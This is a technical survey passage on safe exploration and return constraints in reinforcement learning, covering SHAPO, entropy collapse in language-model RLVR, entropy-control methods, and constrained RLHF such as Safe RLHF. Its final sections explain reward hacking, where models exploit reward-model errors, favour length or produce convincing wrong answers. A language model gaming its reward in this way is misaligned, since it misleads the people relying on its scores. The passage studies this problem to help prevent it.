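Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, published in June 2026, define safe exploration by the total cost of all the policies used in training, together with the tail of the cost distribution. Their method changes only the gradient, so it can be added to CPO, Lagrangian methods and most others that learn from fresh episodes:

1. The agent computes the usual gradient of its objective, such as return minus weighted cost.
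2. It finds the small change to the policy, within a KL divergence of $\delta_{\text{down}}$, that would make the objective worst.
3. It computes the gradient again at this worse policy, using the data it already has.
4. It applies the second gradient to the original policy.

The agent never runs the worse policy. Mani and colleagues interpret it as a pessimistic guess about the current policy, because the parameters are uncertain where data are scarce, and the true performance could be that bad.

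The effect is easiest to see for one action $a$ from a Gaussian policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the action's advantage is $A$, the ordinary gradient is $Aa$. For a positive $a$ and $\rho = \sqrt{2\delta_{\text{down}}}$, SHAPO's gradient is

$$A\,(a \pm \rho)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a^2 - (a \pm \rho)^2}{2}\right),$$

with a minus sign for bad actions and a plus sign for good ones. At $\rho = 0.1$ and $a = 3$, a rare action with an advantage of −10 gets a gradient of length 39 instead of 30. With an advantage of +10, it gets 23. For a common action at $a = 1$, the length changes by only 1% either way. The policy therefore retreats quickly from rare disasters and is slow to chase rare successes.

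This calculation gives each action its own perturbation, while the algorithm uses one for the whole batch. The calculation also uses a larger perturbation than most of the experiments do. At the experiments' most common setting, $\delta_{\text{down}} = 0.0001$, the bad action's gradient would grow by about 4%.

Mani and colleagues measured cumulative cost directly. On two Safety Gym tasks, they averaged cost per step over 10 million steps, and for an ant and a two-legged walker, they counted falls over 5 million. With five runs per setting, adding SHAPO to existing methods improved safety, return or both on every task. It also shortened the upper tail of episode costs, lowering the 95th percentile for the ant. For the walker, that percentile stayed near one fall per episode, so they reported the 80th instead. This means that at least about one walker episode in twenty must still have ended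 in a fall. SHAPO has no guarantee on cost, and too large a $\delta_{\text{down}}$ makes training unstable.

### What each method needs, and the case for a return floor

| Method | Needed in advance | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Way back | Home state, prior belief about the environment | Chance of getting stuck |
| Safety critic | Failure signal | Probability of failure, once the critic is accurate |
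| Nearest-action filter | Model that predicts unsafe steps | Cost of each step |
| ActSafe | Cost signal, safe policies, calibrated model | Expected cost of every policy it runs |
| SOOPER | Cost signal, trusted policy, calibrated model | Expected cost of every episode |
| COX-Q | Cost signal | Predicted cost of exploratory actions |
| SHAPO | Cost signal, in the safety experiments | Nothing strictly; makes rare failures less frequent |

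A return floor needs none of this, except that the stricter methods must start from a safe policy. The agent's existing reward is enough, provided it reflects the harm. A designer can also make the floor stricter about breakages by penalising them more. In the opening example, if a breakage led to a return of −9,900 instead of −500, a floor of 90 would allow at most one in 1,000 episodes to end that way.

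Experiments give this reply some support. Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to PPO without a cost signal. The ant and the walker fell less often and learned faster, because a fall ended the episode and forfeited the remaining reward. SHAPO made little difference on a simulated cheetah, which cannot fail in this way. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues included an agent that lost 10 points of reward per failure, and it failed more often than the one with a safety critic. The penalized agent had no return floor, and a larger penalty might have worked better.

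The harder problem is that a penalty lets the agent offset failures with extra reward. If the machine in the example learns to work faster and earns 110 in a good episode, the same floor of 90 allows twice as many breakages. A separate limit on breakages would stay at 0.1%. Wendl and colleagues keep cost separate from reward for this reason, so that an agent can't make up for harmful behaviour with high performance.

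A separate limit doesn't make rare failures easier to measure. At a breakage rate of 0.1%, 100,000 episodes contain only about 100 breakages, so the estimated rate still has a standard error of about 10% of its value. Only outside knowledge, such as a model or a trusted policy, reduces the number of episodes needed. The two kinds of limit can also be combined, and Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method accepts a floor on expected total reward alongside the requirement that the agent have a way back.

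## Exploration and return limits in language-model training

Policy gradient methods are also used to train language models. The policy gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and an episode is a complete response. The reward usually comes only at the end, so the return is the score of the whole response. In maths and programming, a program can check the answer and score it 1 or 0. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For open-ended requests, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between responses to predict which ones they would prefer. Training on these predicted preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

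Exploration comes from sampling. A language model is a softmax policy, so it can answer the same prompt in many ways. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them. In the notation of *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), every token of a response $y$ with reward $r(y)$ gets the advantage

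$$A = \frac{r(y) - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct, the tokens in those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the tokens in the other six get −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt because every response gets the same reward.

A language model needs to explore during training because a model that always gives the same response can't discover a better one. When the model trains on practice problems, a wrong answer does no damage, so a limit on the final policy is usually enough.

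### Entropy collapse

As reward rises, responses tend to lose variety, which is called entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families and tracked the average entropy of the next-token distribution. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps, rising to 94% and 93% by step 800. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same decline in a search agent, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

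Whether an update lowers entropy depends on which response it rewards. Suppose a model gives one response 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, for an entropy of 0.33. Rewarding the common response until its probability reaches 95% lowers entropy to 0.20, while rewarding the rare one until it reaches 20% raises entropy to 0.50. Cui and colleagues showed that, to first order, entropy changes by minus the covariance between an action's log-probability and the change in its score. A pretrained model's more likely choices are usually its better ones, so the covariance stayed positive throughout their test and entropy kept falling. A few tokens accounted for most of this decline. At the first training step of one model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

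Researchers usually measure how much exploration a model loses in training with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training changes this to 90% for one and zero for the other. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%. Real losses are smaller. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the pass@256 of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 68.3% to 66.8% after reinforcement learning. A sampling policy that used the trained model's token choices differently reached 72.5%, with a pass@1 only about one point below the trained model's. So the trained model had learned something useful that its own pass@256 did not reflect.

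*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes diversity collapse to training on problems that the model can already solve. With eight samples per problem, the model learns only from problems where at least one sample succeeds. A problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@64 of 99.98%, so further training on it can hardly raise pass@64 but still narrows the policy. Researchers disagree about whether this is inevitable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites work in which the original model overtakes the trained one on pass@$k$ at large $k$, and other work arguing that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead.

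### How much variety a required accuracy allows

For right-or-wrong answers, there is an exact limit on how much variety a given accuracy allows. Suppose a question has $K$ correct responses and $M$ wrong ones, and the model is correct with probability $C$. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of the whole response into three parts:

$$H = H_b(C) + C\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-C)\,H_{\text{wrong}}.$$

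The first part, $H_b(C) = -C\log C - (1-C)\log(1-C)$, is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct. The others are the variety among correct responses and among wrong ones. A distribution over $K$ responses has an entropy of at most $\log K$, which it reaches when all are equally likely. Therefore

$$H \le H_b(C) + C\log K + (1-C)\log M.$$

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) derived this bound in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* by finding the policy with the most entropy at a given expected reward. This policy spreads probability $C$ evenly over the correct responses and the rest evenly over the wrong ones. The table shows the bound for 100 possible responses, 10 of them correct. Entropy is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

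| Share that must be correct | Maximum entropy | Equally likely responses with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (uniform choice) | 4.61 | 100 |
| 50% | 4.09 | 60 |
| 90% | 2.85 | 17 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 10 |

A floor below 10% costs nothing, since uniform choice already meets it. Above that, every increase in the floor lowers the maximum, and the loss is larger when few responses are correct. Raising the floor from 50% to 90% costs 1.25 nats with ten correct responses and 2.21 with only one. (These figures follow the proof by Jiang and colleagues. Their main theorem has $\log(N/K)$, with $N = K + M$, where it should have $\log(M/K)$.)

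This limit does not explain entropy collapse by itself. Even a perfectly accurate model could keep 2.30 nats of entropy by using all ten correct responses equally often. Plain reward does not favor this, because always repeating one correct response earns just as much.

Cui and colleagues found a different relation by fitting a curve to their training runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy on test problems, $H$ is now the average entropy per token, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. As entropy falls from 1 to 0.5, accuracy rises by $1.07a$. The next fall, from 0.5 to zero, adds only $0.65a$, and accuracy then stops at $b - a$. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps for a family of Qwen2.5 models, they predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

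The bound limits what any policy could achieve, while the curve describes runs that did nothing to preserve entropy. The two also measure entropy differently. A 1,000-token response with an average of 0.07 nats per token has a total entropy of 70 nats, equivalent to roughly $10^{30}$ equally likely responses, although most of them may differ only in wording. The curve also does not show that higher entropy must mean lower accuracy. Cui and colleagues found no clear relation between the two once they controlled entropy, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that any correlation depended heavily on the task.

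### Entropy terms and altered clipping

The simplest way to preserve variety is an entropy bonus, but Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not outperform other methods. A penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

*SAGE* (2026) explains why a bonus is such a blunt tool. With weight $\alpha$ on entropy and weight $\beta$ on the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is

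$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and no bonus, a correct response is 7.4 times as likely as a wrong one with the same probability under the reference model. A bonus with $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces this to 2.7 because it makes the probabilities of all responses more equal, including the wrong ones.

Some methods control entropy directly. *PAEC* (2026) adds a penalty only when the average entropy at selected tokens falls below a minimum, and *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) makes entropy follow a curve the designer chooses. Neither method prevents return from falling.

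Another approach changes the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which usually stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. For a token at 1%, that limit is 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Clip-Higher, part of the DAPO algorithm, raises the factor to 1.28 to give rare tokens more room. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the clipping limits affect entropy even when rewards are random, so some of the change in entropy is unrelated to learning the task.

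Cui and colleagues instead act on the few tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov ignores the gradient for a random selection of them, and KL-Cov penalises changes to those with the highest values. Averaging the seven test scores in their results gives 39.1% for GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, 39.8% with Clip-Higher, 41.7% with Clip-Cov and 41.1% with KL-Cov. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages are 45.2%, 46.5%, 50.6% and 51.6%. (The averages printed in the paper differ slightly.)

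Yu and colleagues compared six algorithms in smaller training runs, one per algorithm. Single-attempt accuracy is the average over five maths tests, and pass@64 is for one of them, MATH500. EP-GRPO and GTPO are GRPO variants that use entropy in other ways.

| Method | 3B model: single attempt | 3B model: pass@64 | 7B model: single attempt | 7B model: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1 | 92.8 | 19.5 | 94.8 |
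| GRPO | 24.4 | 93.0 | 31.7 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 24.4 | 91.2 | 33.4 | 92.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 93.2 | 28.6 | – |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 93.6 | 35.7 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8 | 93.2 | 31.0 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 85.6 | 31.4 | 89.6 |

The single-attempt rankings don't follow the entropy levels. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still matched GRPO in single attempts, but it lost the most at 64 attempts. Small differences mean little, because one problem on the smallest tests changes the average by 0.7 points.

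The Clip-Cov figure for the 7B model comes from just before training failed. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% and never recovered. Responses ran up to the length limit without giving an answer, and once nearly every sample was wrong, there were no reward differences to learn from. Clip-Cov does not include a return floor, which is meant to prevent this kind of collapse.

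Yu and colleagues also found that wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones, so part of a fall in entropy may come from making fewer mistakes. But every trained model they could measure also lost some variety among correct solution strategies, keeping between 84% and 99.9% of the original effective number of strategies. Pass@k can miss this loss because, as *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out, it depends on the total probability of correct responses, not on how that probability is spread among them.

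### Help from an expert and rewards for sets

A model cannot learn from correct responses that it never samples. MENTOR, the method of Jiang and colleagues, gets help from a stronger model at the points where the learner is unsure. At each token it samples from

$$(1-w)\,\pi_\theta + w\,\pi_{\text{expert}}, \qquad w = \min\{1,\ H_t/h\},$$

where $H_t$ is the learner's entropy at that token and $h$ is the 95th percentile of token entropies in the batch. If $h$ is 2 nats, the expert has a weight of 5% at a token with an entropy of 0.1 and makes the whole choice at 2 or above. The learner trains on its own responses as usual. From the guided responses, it learns only when they score above its own average, and the weight on this part falls to zero over 120 steps.

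Over nine tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with MENTOR had an average single-attempt score of 46.7%, compared with 42.8% with ordinary training. Copying whole expert solutions gave no improvement. Ordinary training left pass@32 unchanged or lower than before training, while MENTOR raised it by 9.2% on average. However, MENTOR needs a stronger model with the same vocabulary.

Other methods score several responses together. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses pass@k as the reward. If each response is correct with probability $p$, pass@k rises at a rate of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ as $p$ increases. For $k = 8$, this rate is 5.6 at $p = 0.05$ but 0.06 at $p = 0.5$, so training concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

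*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of responses by multiplying its average reward by its diversity. A language model groups the responses by strategy to measure diversity. Each response gets the average advantage of the sets that contain it, so a wrong response can get a positive advantage if it uses a new strategy. Orney and colleagues report improvements in pass@k of up to 20% on maths tests.

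Multiplying the two scores keeps training from optimizing only one of them, but it does not guarantee a minimum reward. Suppose diversity is the number of distinct strategies divided by the number of responses. Four correct responses that use the same strategy score $1 \times 0.25 = 0.25$. A set with two correct and two wrong responses, using three strategies, scores $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. The second set scores higher even though its average reward is half as large.

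### A return floor that becomes a weight

None of the methods above imposes a return constraint. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, start from one:

$$\max_\pi\ H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] \ge R,$$

where $R$ is the expected reward of a model trained by ordinary RLHF. This has the same form as maximising an intrinsic reward above a return floor. The solution is $\pi(y|x) \propto e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For right-or-wrong answers, it is the policy that reaches the entropy bound.

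The multiplier $\lambda$ needed to meet an accuracy floor depends on how often the model already answers the question correctly. If 10 of 100 responses are correct, a floor of 90% requires $\lambda = 4.39$. If only one is correct, the same multiplier gives an accuracy of 45%, and the floor requires $\lambda = 6.79$. Pan and colleagues set $\lambda$ in advance and do not adjust it when reward falls, so in practice their method, QEMPO, uses it as a fixed weight on reward. In early runs, entropy rose too far and reward dropped sharply. They then encouraged entropy only where the model's answers were correct, which helped but still does not enforce $R$.

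On maths problems, the revised method had about the same pass@1 as RLHF and higher pass@k at large $k$, especially on hard problems. In a separate test on general conversation, QEMPO produced more varied responses than RLHF on all four models. Its quality scores were also slightly higher, though for two of the models the difference was within one standard deviation.

### Limits on harm and on reward-model scores

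Actual constraints are more common in RLHF, where a response can be helpful and harmful at once. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains two models on separate human judgments, a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. The language model then solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

PPO trains the language model on $r - \lambda c$, where $r is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ is a weight adjusted during training. This treats training as a constrained Markov decision process with harm as the cost. Harm can exceed the limit before $\lambda$ has risen enough to reduce it. The limit also applies only to average harm, so many harmless responses can offset a very harmful one.

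*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and adds a constraint that must hold with high probability. A later method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. ZO-LBPG, Chen and colleagues' barrier method, is meant to keep every policy within the harm limit during training as well.

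A constraint can also set a minimum score. *L3Ms* (2024) trains a model on ordinary text prediction while requiring minimum average scores from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. These minimums are return floors like those used for other agents, except that the return is a learned score. Learning the multipliers proved extremely sensitive to the learning rate, so the paper's method sets them another way.

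Moskovitz and colleagues used a threshold for the opposite purpose, to stop training from raising the model's score indefinitely. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version that first trains several models without restraint and compares their scores with those of a more reliable "gold" reward model. It takes the most cautious estimate of the score at which true quality stops improving, then trains the final model to reach that score while staying close to the original model.

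### Why a high score is not enough

Such a threshold makes sense because a reward model only approximates what people want. Gao and colleagues studied this problem by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its choices. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, training against a smaller model almost always raised the score that model gave, but the gold model's score rose only up to a point. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

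Suppose good responses score 8, but the reward model mistakenly gives 10 to one kind of bad response. A model can meet a floor of 7 on the average score by giving only good responses or only bad ones of this kind. A floor of 9 is worse, because the model can meet it only by giving the bad kind at least half the time. Training makes these bad responses more common even if the original model rarely gave them, since it raises the probability of whatever scores highest.

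Reward model errors can be hard to notice. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that longer responses account for much of the apparent improvement from RLHF, and that training can make wrong answers more convincing. Averaging several reward models helps less when they make the same mistakes. Answer checkers have a narrower version of this problem, since they can reward invalid reasoning that reaches the right answer.

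More samples do not correct errors in the reward model's scores, because a confidence limit on the average score accounts only for chance in the sampling. A designer could measure how far the scores are from human judgments on the original model's responses and raise the floor by that amount, but the error may grow as the policy changes. For example, if errors can be as large as 10, moving 5% of the probability to badly scored responses can add 0.5 to the average error.

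Keeping the trained model close to the original one limits this growth only while the change is small. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, and at that point Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much probability could have moved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends checking the final system with new human judgments, adversarial prompts and separate safety tests, whatever its reward-model score.
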